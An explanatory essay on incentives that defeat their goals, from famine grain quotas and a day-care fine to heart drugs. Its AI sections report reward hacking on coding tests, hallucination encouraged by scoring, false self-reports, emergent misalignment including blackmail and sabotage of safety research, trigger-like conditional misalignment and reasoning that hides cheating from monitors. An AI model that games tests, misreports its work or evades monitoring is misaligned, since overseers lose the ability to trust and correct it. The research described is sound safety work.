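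False reports led to deaths because the state used them to decide how much grain to take. Suppose a village harvests 100 tonnes and needs 60 to eat, and the state takes 30% of the reported harvest. If the local official reports the harvest honestly, the village keeps 70 tonnes. If the official reports 150 tonnes, the state takes 45 and the village keeps 55, so it goes hungry.

Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, tried to measure how much officials' ambition contributed to China's Great Leap famine. They compared provinces governed by full members of the Communist Party's Central Committee with provinces governed by alternate members, who had less power and status and so more to gain from promotion. Provinces under alternate members had about 3% higher excess grain procurement and roughly one more excess death per thousand people. Kung and Chen concluded that political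 rank alone could explain 16.83% of the excess death rate.

The *American Political Science Review*, which published the article, warned in an *Expression of Concern* (2023) that it may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable, and that the original data are unavailable. The notice refers readers to a critique by Dali Yang, Huayu Xu and Ran Tao, and to a later article by Kung, who co-wrote the original. That later article, *The Emperor Strikes Back* (2014), retested the claim on officials ranked close to the line between full and alternate membership, who should have been similar in other respects. It again found a difference in how much grain the two groups procured.

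Even if that result holds, it concerns the amount of grain that officials took, not whether they reported honestly. An ambitious official could strip a province of grain without lying about the harvest. Some economists also argue that the government kept its earlier, high quotas after output fell, which would have led it to take too much grain even without false reports. The famine is plausibly a case where officials hid bad news and people died as a result, but these studies don't measure how many deaths the hiding caused.

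### Immunity for people who report themselves

Someone who reports a fault is sure to be penalized, while someone who keeps quiet is penalized only if the fault is discovered anyway. Silence therefore brings a smaller penalty on average unless discovery is certain, and raising the penalty widens the gap. With a $1,000 fine and a 10% chance of discovery, a pilot who reports a mistake pays $1,000, while one who says nothing pays $100 on average.

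If the regulator waives the fine for pilots who report their mistakes, reporting costs nothing, while silence still costs $100 on average. This works only because the regulator keeps fining pilots who stay quiet and get caught. A discount could also work, but only if it brought the fine for a reported mistake below $100. If the fine were only halved to $500, pilots would still pay less on average by staying quiet.

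American aviation has had such a scheme since the 1970s. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send incident reports to the space agency NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it generally waives the fine or licence suspension if the pilot broke the rule unintentionally and reported promptly. If the waiver also covered deliberate violations, pilots could escape the penalty for them by filing a report. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents either.

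People have used the scheme heavily, but its effect on safety is hard to isolate. Aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades, and the immunity was open to everyone, so there is no obvious comparison group. Counting reports doesn't show the effect either, because the number rises both when flying becomes more dangerous and when pilots become more candid. The content of the reports is more useful, since one clear account of a misleading runway sign may be enough to get the sign replaced.

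### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they confidently state plausible falsehoods, when they could instead answer "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models keep guessing partly because most tests score "I don't know" no higher than a wrong answer. Of ten popular tests examined in the paper, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

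Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its average score is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

If a test gives one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing is never worse than saying "I don't know", and it is better on average whenever the guess has any chance of being right. A model that guesses 365 unknown birthdays at random will, on average, get one right and 364 wrong, which still beats the zero scored by a model that answers "I don't know" every time. When Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

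These scores influence models even if developers never train on the tests, because developers use them to choose training methods and decide which version to release. Kalai and colleagues trace the origin of hallucinations to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, rather than to the scoring. They expect a model to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays if 20% of birthdays appear only once in that text. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, adds that models can still avoid hallucinating by abstaining.

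*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the work, gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and got more than three-quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors. An overseer who went by accuracy would pick the less reliable model. The example shows accuracy and reliability diverging between two models, but it doesn't establish that testing for accuracy has left models less truthful than they would otherwise have been.

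### What a wrong answer should cost

Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for errors and telling the model how many. If an error costs L points and "I don't know" still scores 0, answering has a positive average score when

p − (1 − p)L > 0, or p > L / (1 + L).

A test makes answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t if it sets the penalty L to t/(1 − t), because L/(1 + L) then equals t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2, which the 2026 version corrects.) The table gives the average score for answering at different confidence levels.

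| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | 1 point (t = 0.5) | 3 points (t = 0.75) | 9 points (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A test can create the same incentive by awarding t points for "I don't know" and 0 for an error.

Kalai and colleagues gave 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They tested a simple way to reduce hallucination, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, this method lowered every model's accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 42% for GPT-5. When the scoring deducted 1 point for each error and the question included an explanation of the scoring, the method raised every model's score, from 0.46 to 0.55 for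 Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-5. A developer choosing by score would therefore adopt the method only if errors were penalized.

Explaining the scoring did not make the models cautious enough. Without the method, all four scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

Some developers have already changed their scoring. Kalai and colleagues cite the "net score" in Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, which subtracts a point for each error, so guessing is worthwhile only above 50% confidence. That threshold is too low for a question about the weight limit of a lift, and perhaps too high for one about what an acronym stands for.

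Stating the penalty in each question avoids this problem, but Kalai and colleagues acknowledge two limits. People rarely tell a model how sure they want it to be, so a model could do well on such tests and still misjudge the stakes in ordinary use. Sorting every answer into correct, incorrect or "I don't know" also doesn't work for a biography with one wrong date, or for an answer that begins "I would guess".

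### Training a model to abstain

Developers can put the same penalties into training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. The reward has to be moderate because, if abstaining earned 0.75, a model that is never more than 60% sure of an answer would score best by refusing every question.

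A fixed penalty also trains a model for a single threshold. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), one earlier project used a penalty of 1 throughout, and another trained a separate model for each penalty. The paper's method trains one model to follow whatever confidence target it receives, and the paper reports that this largely preserves the model's general abilities.

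Another approach is to have the model state its confidence and reward it when that confidence matches its chance of being right, but this can favor deliberate errors. Let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, let c be the stated confidence, and let the reward be 1 − (y − c)². A model that answers honestly and has a 60% chance of being right earns the most on average, 0.76, by stating 60%. If it deliberately answers wrongly and states 0%, it earns 1. Adding a point for each right answer fixes this, because the honest answer then averages 1.36 and the deliberate error still earns 1.

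*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found this behaviour in experiments. Two exploitable rewards, meant to make models honest about their uncertainty, lowered accuracy in all but one case. The models mostly used abstention to be wrong, since the experiments counted it as an error.

### Rewarding the confession separately

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that avoids penalizing a model for reporting its own faults. After the model answers, it is asked to write a confession in which it lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed them, and notes any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and that score never affects the reward for the main answer.

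Four OpenAI researchers, quoted on Willison's blog (2026), compare this to an anonymous tip line. The difference is that a model can be rewarded for reporting its own misbehavior and keep any reward the misbehavior earned. That is more generous than the aviation scheme, which only spares the pilot a penalty.

OpenAI trained a version of its model GPT-5 Thinking this way and gave it tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, it broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That figure appears, from OpenAI's definition, to be a share of all cases, so the share of violations the model failed to confess would be higher. If it broke instructions in 40% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 11% of its violations.

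In one task, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote sentences of other lengths but labelled them "(12)" and "(18)". Its confession stated that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI also trained a model using a weak, easily fooled grader to score both its answers and its confessions. The grader's scores for the answers rose while their accuracy, as judged by a stronger evaluator, fell. The confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model confessed in nearly every case where it had broken an instruction. OpenAI thinks this happened because a truthful account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than a false one that can get past the grader.

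*Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a critical response on the forum LessWrong, doubts that honesty will remain the easiest option for models. It argues that checking a confession's claim that an answer is fine is as hard as checking the answer. It accepts that the training can help while models are bad at predicting which false statements will go undetected, but that advantage may shrink as models improve.

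OpenAI describes the work as a small proof of concept and says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it. Most of the violations that confessions missed came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model had not recognised. Developers may be tempted to use confessions to penalise the answers they describe. If they did, training would favour confessions that leave the fault out, and the developers would be repeating the error of the hospital manager who disciplines nurses for what they report.

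### Penalties on visible reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs that a model is planning to cheat. Penalising those signs can remove them without stopping the cheating. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, sets out initial guidelines for training its most advanced models. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning.

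OpenAI accidentally let graders see the models' reasoning in some of the training of recent models, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside assessment of OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI concluded that these incidents were less concerning than it had feared, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. But OpenAI still expects that enough training pressure on the reasoning would make it less useful for monitoring.

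## What a fine or a reward tells the agent

When a manager disciplines a nurse for reporting a mistake, the nurse also learns what sort of manager she works for. Most incentives carry information of this kind. The size of a fine suggests how serious an act is. A published penalty lets people work out consequences they previously had to guess. A payment can suggest that a task is unpleasant, or that people don't usually do it as a favour. Sometimes these conclusions weaken people's reasons to behave well by more than the money strengthens them, and the incentive works against its goal.

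*La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) cites research from 1997 in which Swiss citizens were less willing to accept a nuclear waste site near their homes when offered compensation. They may have been willing out of civic duty and disliked being paid for it. They may also have taken the offer as a sign of danger.

Suppose a resident thinks there is a 20% chance that a site is dangerous, and that living beside it would cost her $50,000 if it is and $1,000 if it isn't. Her expected cost is 0.2 × 50,000 + 0.8 × 1,000 = $10,800. She also believes that the authorities offer compensation for 90% of dangerous sites but only 30% of safe ones. Once they make an offer, the chance of danger becomes

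(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 43%,

and her expected cost rises to $22,000. Any compensation below $11,200 therefore leaves her less willing than no offer at all.

Economists call it crowding out when an incentive displaces a motive people already had, such as duty or kindness, and crowding in when it strengthens one. The resident in this example has no such motive to lose and only updates her estimate of the danger. An observer would see the same drop in willingness in either case, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart, including in the most famous study of a fine.

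### Late parents in Haifa

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m. If a parent was late, a teacher had to wait with the child, and the contract mentioned no consequence for the parent.

For four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. They then introduced a fine in six centres, chosen at random, and left the other four as a comparison group. Parents learned from a notice on the bulletin board that they would pay 10 shekels per child, then about $2.70, if they were more than 10 minutes late. This was on top of a monthly fee of 1,400 shekels. After 12 weeks the researchers removed the fine without explanation and counted for another four weeks. The figures are average late arrivals per centre per week, calculated from the results for each centre.

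| Centres | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

In the fined centres, the share of pick-ups that were late rose from about 5% to about 10%. The rise took a few weeks, and late arrivals averaged 12.3 in the first four weeks of the fine. The rise was statistically significant, and the fined and unfined centres had not differed significantly before the fine.

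This is better evidence of inversion than most of the historical cases, because the researchers assigned the fine at random. The fine also penalised lateness itself, which left parents hardly any gap between proxy and goal to exploit. Lateness still increased, so this is an inversion without a divergence. An owner who cared only about money might not have considered it an inversion, since the fines went to her and not to the teacher who stayed behind.

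The fine was also the same for a delay of 11 minutes as for an hour, so it gave people who were already late enough to be fined no reason to hurry. The researchers counted late arrivals, not minutes, so the results don't show whether delays grew longer as well as more frequent.

### The worst that could happen

Gneezy and Rustichini's first explanation is that the fine reassured parents. Before the fine, parents who were often late didn't know how the centre would respond, and it might even have refused to keep their child. Parents could infer from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst that would happen.

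Let v be the value of a late pick-up to a parent, f the fine, L the cost of having the child excluded, and q the chance that one more late pick-up leads to exclusion. The parent comes late if

v > f + qL.

Suppose v is 25 shekels and L is 2,000. The parent thinks the owner is equally likely to be strict or lenient, and that a strict owner has a 4% chance of excluding the child after one more late pick-up. Then q is 2% and the expected cost of being late is 40 shekels, which is more than v, so the parent comes on time. When the owner introduces a fine of 10 shekels, the parent concludes that she is lenient. Now q is zero and being late costs only 10 shekels, which is less than v, so the parent comes late. Removing the fine doesn't restore the fear of exclusion, so lateness stays high.

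These numbers are invented, but the reasoning follows a game by Gneezy and Rustichini in which strict owners can exclude a child and lenient ones can only charge a fine. Parents don't know which type they face, so they keep their lateness just low enough that neither type finds it worthwhile to act. If an owner introduces a fine, parents can infer that the owner is lenient. No owner in the game would introduce one while parents kept to that level, but in Haifa the researchers made the decision, not the owners, so some parents may have mistaken a strict owner for a lenient one.

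The paper's second explanation, the one people usually repeat, is moral. Parents had seen the teacher's waiting as a kindness they shouldn't abuse, but once the centre charged for lateness, they saw it as a service they could buy. This explains why lateness rose but not why it stayed high after the centre dropped the fine, so Gneezy and Rustichini add a further norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity". They concede that needing three norms to explain three facts is not ideal.

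They do offer some support from another experiment, in which they paid people 60 shekels to take part and asked them 50 questions from an IQ test. People promised an extra tenth of a shekel for each right answer did worse than people who heard nothing about extra money. Fear of exclusion can't explain that result, though people may have taken the tiny payment as a sign that the answers didn't matter much.

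Lateness might also encourage more lateness. If a teacher is already waiting for one child, a second late parent hardly inconveniences her further. A fine that led a few parents to come late could have made others feel free to do the same, and the lateness might have continued after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini conclude that their data can't rule out either of their two main explanations.

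### Doubts and a second study

The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein, quoted on Econlib, doubted that the researchers had carried out the experiment as described, in a country where he thought authorities rarely enforced rules. He said that nobody had checked the accuracy of the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers.

The count didn't fall after the centres stopped billing parents, even though they would have had less reason to keep careful records. This makes it less likely that better record-keeping explains the rise during the fine.

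*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the experiment in ten centres over 18 weeks, again fining late parents 10 shekels in six of them. Gneezy and Rustichini changed parts of the design at Rubinstein's suggestion, and the centres' managers agreed to let him call them. Lateness stayed flat in the centres without a fine and rose again in those with one, where this time it was significantly higher after the fine ended than during it. Both main explanations allow for this, because lateness was now free and neither fear nor guilt held parents back.

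The second study also followed individual families, and those who had been late most often before the fine increased their lateness the most. This fits the information explanation fairly well, since frequent latecomers had the most to fear from an unspecified penalty. If guilt had been the main restraint, punctual parents might have changed the most, although they may have had less use for extra time. The same researchers ran both studies, and the second is only a short report.

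Other researchers described the day-care situation to people in an online survey. Respondents said that a fine would make them late less often, and they went back to their original answers once it ended. The survey is a weak test of the information explanation, because people who only imagine a fine don't spend weeks finding out how an owner reacts. It is more of a problem for the moral explanation, because respondents showed little sign that the fine had displaced their social motives.

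### A fine that worked

In January 2013 the French city of Asnières-sur-Seine began fining parents who were late to collect children from its 32 after-school centres. Deschamps and Pénin estimate that late pick-ups fell from 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013, a drop of almost 40%. The city's scheme differed from Haifa's in several ways.

| | Haifa | Asnières-sur-Seine |
|---|---|---|
| Size of fine | 10 shekels for any delay over 10 minutes | €1 to €10 per quarter-hour, depending on family income |
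| Further penalty | None mentioned | Possible exclusion of the child |
| Introduction | Notice on a board | Letters, notices and press articles, after a year of meetings that included parents |
| Reason given | Some parents had been late | The trouble lateness caused staff |
| Late pick-ups beforehand | About 5% | About 0.6% |

Parents in Asnières also got one free delay of up to 15 minutes each school year, but the city charged them for that first delay if they were late again. A couple with two children would pay €12 for an hour's delay if each parent earned the minimum wage, which was more than either parent earned in an hour.

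All the explanations for Haifa are consistent with this result. The fine was high enough to matter, and the city's appeals on behalf of its staff may have preserved the moral reason to arrive on time. The city also warned that it might exclude children whose parents kept coming late, without giving the exact conditions. In the notation used above, q stayed above zero. Deschamps and Pénin also point out that the fine added to the earlier threat instead of replacing it. The city had not excluded any child when they wrote. Since everything changed at the same time, nobody can tell which feature made the difference.

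The records are also weak. Only 11 of the 32 centres had usable figures for 2012, and Deschamps and Pénin scaled those up to cover all 32. Between January and May, late cases at the 11 fell from 271 in 2012 to 157 in 2013, but they rose at three centres. Those three had reported some of the lowest numbers in 2012, so they may have been lucky that year or left cases out. If directors generally recorded fewer cases before they had to bill parents, the true fall was larger than 40%. The study has no comparison group of cities without a fine, so other changes in 2013 could also have contributed.

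### Separating guilt from fear

A laboratory experiment can remove the fear of an unspecified penalty. In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) paid people in advance for agreeing to do a task. Anyone who broke the agreement kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Some contracts set no payment for breaking the agreement, some set a low one, and some set one in proportion to the extra work. Any such payment went to the partner.

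Average performance was the same under all three contracts, but people who had scored as caring about others did less of the work when they had to pay for breaking the agreement, while more selfish people did more. When the payment went to the experimenter instead of the partner, the caring group became more likely to keep the agreement. Kornhauser and colleagues infer that people treat money paid to the injured party as the price of an exchange, and money paid to someone else as a penalty.

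This is good evidence that the moral explanation can hold for some people. It is harder to apply to Haifa, where the fine went to the owner but the teacher had to wait. The laboratory result is consistent with what happened there if parents saw the owner, with whom they had the contract, as the injured party, but if they saw the teacher that way, it would suggest that the fine should have made them more punctual.

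Two other experiments gave similar but more mixed results. In *Compensation and Incentives to Breach*, participants were more willing to abandon a deal for a better one if the other side would receive damages. In *Fee vs Fine*, penalties led some people to take more money and others to stop taking it. The tendency to stop was stronger when the experimenter called the penalty a fee rather than a fine, the opposite of what we would expect if the word "fine" preserved the sense of wrongdoing. Penalties also changed what participants thought was normal behaviour, which partly explained both responses.

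The average effect therefore depends on who is being fined. Suppose a fine leads 60 of 100 people to break a rule one time fewer each in a year, and the other 40 to break it one more time each because they no longer feel a duty to obey it. Violations fall by 20, but they would rise by 20 if the proportions were reversed. An overseer who first tries the fine on people who mostly kept the rule voluntarily is likely to see violations rise.

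### Cheating that spreads

The closest counterpart in machine learning is the way a model changes when its training rewards cheating. Late in 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks with tests that the models could fool. Jose and Stastny (2026) recount in *Shallow Beliefs* that the models that learned to cheat also started to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety research, none of which the training had rewarded.

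When training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour in unrelated situations, researchers call it emergent misalignment. They first described it in models trained to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws. These models then gave harmful or deceptive answers to ordinary questions.

Jose and Stastny reproduced the spread from cheating to other behaviour with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model that anyone can download. They altered the test cases for 103 programming problems so that a correct program would fail. The instructions hinted at ways to cheat, such as stopping the program before any test ran, or recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it cheated almost every time by the end.

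They then put the models in situations unrelated to programming. In one, the model found out that its company was about to install a system for detecting misaligned AI, and it had information it could use to blackmail someone into stopping the installation. In another, the model was a trading assistant that would gain influence if one more human colleague broke the financial rules, and it could fabricate the violation. An automated auditor also tried 101 other scenarios and graded eight kinds of misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny averaged the ten scores, and a higher average meant worse behaviour.

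In the five runs where the model learned to cheat, it scored between 0.25 and 0.36, clearly higher than before training. Scores did not rise this way in runs where the model never learned to cheat, or in models trained on a repaired version of the tasks. On this measure, the reward worked against part of the developer's goal, since the model behaved worse than it would have without the training. But the scenarios were built to tempt the model, and another language model did the grading, so the scores don't show how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

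One explanation for the spread is that the model learns a general habit of gaming whoever evaluates it. Wang and colleagues argue for this explanation, saying that a model can come to treat the evaluator as separate from the task. Another is that human writing associates cheating with bad character, so training a model to cheat also makes it more like the sort of person who cheats. The next experiment helps distinguish between these explanations.

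### Permission to cheat

MacDiarmid and colleagues found that they could largely prevent the spread by adding a line to the training instructions saying that cheating was acceptable. Researchers call this inoculation prompting. Jose and Stastny got the same result with instructions such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". Their inoculated models still learned to cheat, but had misalignment scores close to those of models that had never cheated.

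If the spread came only from practice at gaming an evaluator, permission to cheat should not have helped, because the inoculated models had just as much practice. The result favours the explanation based on character. A model behaves like a dishonest programmer when it cheats against its instructions, but it is only following them when it cheats on request.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used the method for a different purpose, to keep a model from learning the bad behaviour itself. They trained models to imitate example answers instead of rewarding the models' own answers. In one of their four experiments, every example was a program that passed the visible test by cheating. They added an instruction to write code that works only on that test and fails on other inputs, then left the instruction out when they tested the model. The model cheated less than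 one trained without the instruction. With two of the four instructions they tried, it also wrote correct programs more often than before training, probably because the examples still taught it the format and the programming language.

Part of the reason may be that the instruction leaves the model with less to learn. If a model either cheats or answers honestly, and cheats with probability p, the standard method of training on an example of cheating pushes it towards cheating with a strength proportional to 1 − p. If the model cheats 5% of the time without being asked, 1 − p is 0.95. If an instruction to cheat raises p to 90%, 1 − p is only 0.10.

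Wichers and colleagues found some support for this. Instructions that were better at producing the bad behaviour before training generally worked better as inoculations, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases they checked. In the fifth, none of the instructions made the model cheat before training, yet inoculation still worked. The model may have learned to connect cheating with the instruction, and so not to cheat without it.

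### Where inoculation fails

The method's effect depends on wording. In an experiment on sycophancy, Wichers and colleagues trained a model on examples in which the user was always right. An instruction to "behave as if" the user's answer was correct made the model less likely to agree with wrong answers later, but the effect shrank greatly when they changed "behave" to "respond". Results also differ between research groups. Jose and Stastny report that Golechha and colleagues built their own version of the cheating experiment in 2026 and found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested.

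A model can also keep the bad behaviour and show it only in certain contexts. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained eight copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models sometimes gave misaligned answers even when a test began with a harmless instruction. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats the training phrase as a trigger, since restoring it or using a close paraphrase can bring the bad behaviour back. As a remedy, it tests training the inoculated model on its own good answers with the phrase put back in.

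A developer who tests such a model only under ordinary instructions could therefore wrongly conclude that it is safe. A user might supply the trigger by accident, for instance by telling a coding assistant that only the tests matter.

Permitting cheating may also increase it, as the fine in Haifa increased lateness. Jose and Stastny note that inoculation can speed up reward hacking during training. If a developer knows how its tests can be fooled, fixing the tests is better than inoculation because it removes both the cheating and its spread. Inoculation is most useful for flaws that the developer hasn't found or can't feasibly fix.

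### Whether permission works the same way in both

The parent and the model each do something that might be wrong, and a message from the overseer changes what the act means. They differ in that the parent revises a belief about a contract, while training alters the model itself. Jose and Stastny ran an experiment that bears on this difference.

They asked whether a model would be protected if it already believed that cheating was acceptable, without the training instructions saying so. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as useful because it helps developers find and fix flaws. The model seemed convinced. It spoke well of reward hacking when asked directly, defended its view in debates and approved of examples of its own cheating.

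These models said they approved of cheating, but learning to cheat still made them misaligned. Afterward they scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, higher than every run without the documents. A parent who sincerely thought lateness was acceptable, by contrast, would have no reason to feel like a bad person for being late.

Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the link between cheating and misalignment instead of breaking it, as intended. Even before the reinforcement learning, the documents had made the model somewhat more likely to interfere with the monitoring system. In a separate test, documents did succeed in tying reward hacking to particular ethical positions, and models that learned to cheat went on to express those positions. Documents could apparently create a new association more easily than remove an old one. These results come from one model and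 one way of writing the documents, and a larger model might respond differently.

Parents in Haifa kept arriving late after the fine ended because they remembered what they had learned from it. Inoculation, by contrast, succeeds only if the model stops cheating or misbehaving once the developer removes the permission.

Inoculation limits the spread of misconduct from one activity to others. The day-care study can't show whether the fine led to a similar spread, because the researchers counted only late arrivals. A closer comparison would need to record whether the fined parents also became ruder to the teachers, paid their bills late or broke the centre's other rules.

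## Targets that were met and still defeated the goal

The fine in Haifa failed because of how parents reacted to it. An incentive can also produce exactly the behaviour the overseer wanted and still work against the goal, because the overseer was wrong about what that behaviour would lead to.

An overseer may reward a change in the mistaken belief that it will bring about the goal. Or the rewarded step may lead towards the goal, but the overseer rewards it as if it were the goal, so the agent has no reason to go further. A simpler error is to choose a good measure but reward changes in the wrong direction.

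### The campaign against sparrows

In 1958 the Chinese government began a mass campaign against rats, flies, mosquitoes and sparrows. The first three spread disease, and Mao added sparrows because farmers complained that they ate grain. People destroyed nests, broke eggs and banged pots and pans to keep the birds in the air until they dropped from exhaustion. *Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of sparrows killed at about two billion in two years. Researchers doubt the official counts, according to *The Four Pests campaign and China's Great Famine* (VoxDev, 2026), which draws on an interview with one of the study's authors.

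Sparrows eat grain, but in spring and summer they also eat insects, which can make up 70% to 80% of a fledgling's diet. Suppose a sparrow eats 2 kilograms of grain a year, and the insects it eats would have destroyed 5. Killing the sparrow saves 2 kilograms but loses 5 to insects, yet a farmer sees only the grain the sparrow takes. The biologist Zhu Xi warned of this beforehand, pointing out that Frederick the Great of Prussia had tried to eliminate sparrows in 1744, suffered outbreaks of pests and had to import the birds again.

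Nobody had counted China's sparrows before the campaign, so Frank and colleagues used modern bird sightings and data on climate, soil and elevation to estimate how well each of 610 rural counties suited sparrows. Officials had exaggerated the harvests, so the researchers took harvest figures from county histories published in the 1990s, when local compilers no longer had targets to meet. If killing sparrows harmed crops, harvests should have fallen most in the counties that suited sparrows best.

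For each standard deviation of extra suitability for sparrows, a county's rice output in 1958–1961 fell by a further 5.3% and its wheat output by a further 8.7%. Before the campaign, harvests in the more suitable counties had not been falling relative to the others. Sweet potatoes, which grow underground and are less exposed to locusts, did not suffer in the same way, and from 1962 their output clearly rose in the counties that suited sparrows. This pattern fits insect damage better than a general collapse of farming. Frank and colleagues estimate that the campaign cost China about 27 million tonnes of rice and wheat, nearly a fifth of the output lost during the famine of 1959–1961.

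Frank and colleagues also attribute 1.95 million deaths, about 6.5% of the famine's total, to the killing of sparrows. The state made the shortage worse by taking more grain from the counties that suited sparrows, probably because planners expected harvests there to improve. In 1960 a vice premier, Tan Zhenlin, was still claiming that they had improved. Frank and colleagues think that killing sparrows would probably not have caused all these deaths without the mistaken grain quotas.

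The evidence on deaths is weaker than the evidence on harvests. In 1960, the worst year, a one-standard-deviation increase in suitability was associated with 3.3 more deaths per thousand people, against an average death rate of 33.9. Over 1958–1961, the estimate for the same measure is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, but a comparison of the more suitable half of counties with the rest shows a significant increase in deaths.

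The national totals also rest on the assumptions that losses rose in proportion to how well a county suited sparrows, and that a county with no sparrow habitat lost nothing. The true loss was larger if insects spread between counties, and smaller if other Great Leap Forward policies did more damage in the counties that suited sparrows. Frank and colleagues adjusted for several of these policies, including steel production, and the harvest results held. But they had no records of insect numbers, so they inferred that insects caused the losses.

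If these estimates are roughly right, meeting the target hurt the harvest that the campaign was meant to protect, and an official who invented a sparrow count did less harm than one who met the target. In March 1960 Mao decided to replace sparrows with bedbugs on the list of pests.

### Heart drugs that suppressed the wrong thing

Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely than other survivors to die suddenly. In the 1980s many doctors prescribed encainide or flecainide, drugs that suppress these beats. By April 1989 more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs for various heart rhythm problems, according to a manufacturers' estimate cited in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989).

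Extra heartbeats can be linked to death without causing it, so suppressing them may not save lives. Suppose 10% of heart attack survivors with frequent extra beats die within a year, compared with 5% of other survivors. If the beats cause the additional deaths, suppressing them could lower the rate to 5%. But if scarred heart muscle causes both the beats and the deaths, suppressing the beats leaves the rate at 10%, and a drug that suppresses them but itself kills 4% of patients raises it to about 14%. Manheim and Garrabrant call this second case the causal variant of Goodhart's law.

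The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats saved lives. Every patient first took a drug, and patients continued only if their extra beats fell by at least 80% and their short runs of rapid beats by at least 90%, according to the sponsor's summary, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. The drugs had therefore met their target in everyone who went on to the main trial. Researchers then randomly assigned these patients to the drug that had worked for them or to a placebo.

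The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) counted 56 deaths among 730 patients on encainide or flecainide and 22 among 725 on placebo, after an average of ten months. The investigators stopped giving patients either drug. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final totals as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
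| Deaths from abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart deaths | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 | 26 |

The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients who took them, and most of these deaths were of the kind doctors had prescribed the drugs to prevent.

The placebo group provides a baseline because chance decided who got the drug, as in the lottery Campbell recommended. The two groups should therefore have been alike, even in ways nobody measured, apart from small random differences. Earlier records gave no such comparison, and when a heart patient died suddenly, the disease was an obvious explanation. Pratt and Moye (1990) note in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* that drug company data on more than 3,000 patients had shown no sign of this danger.

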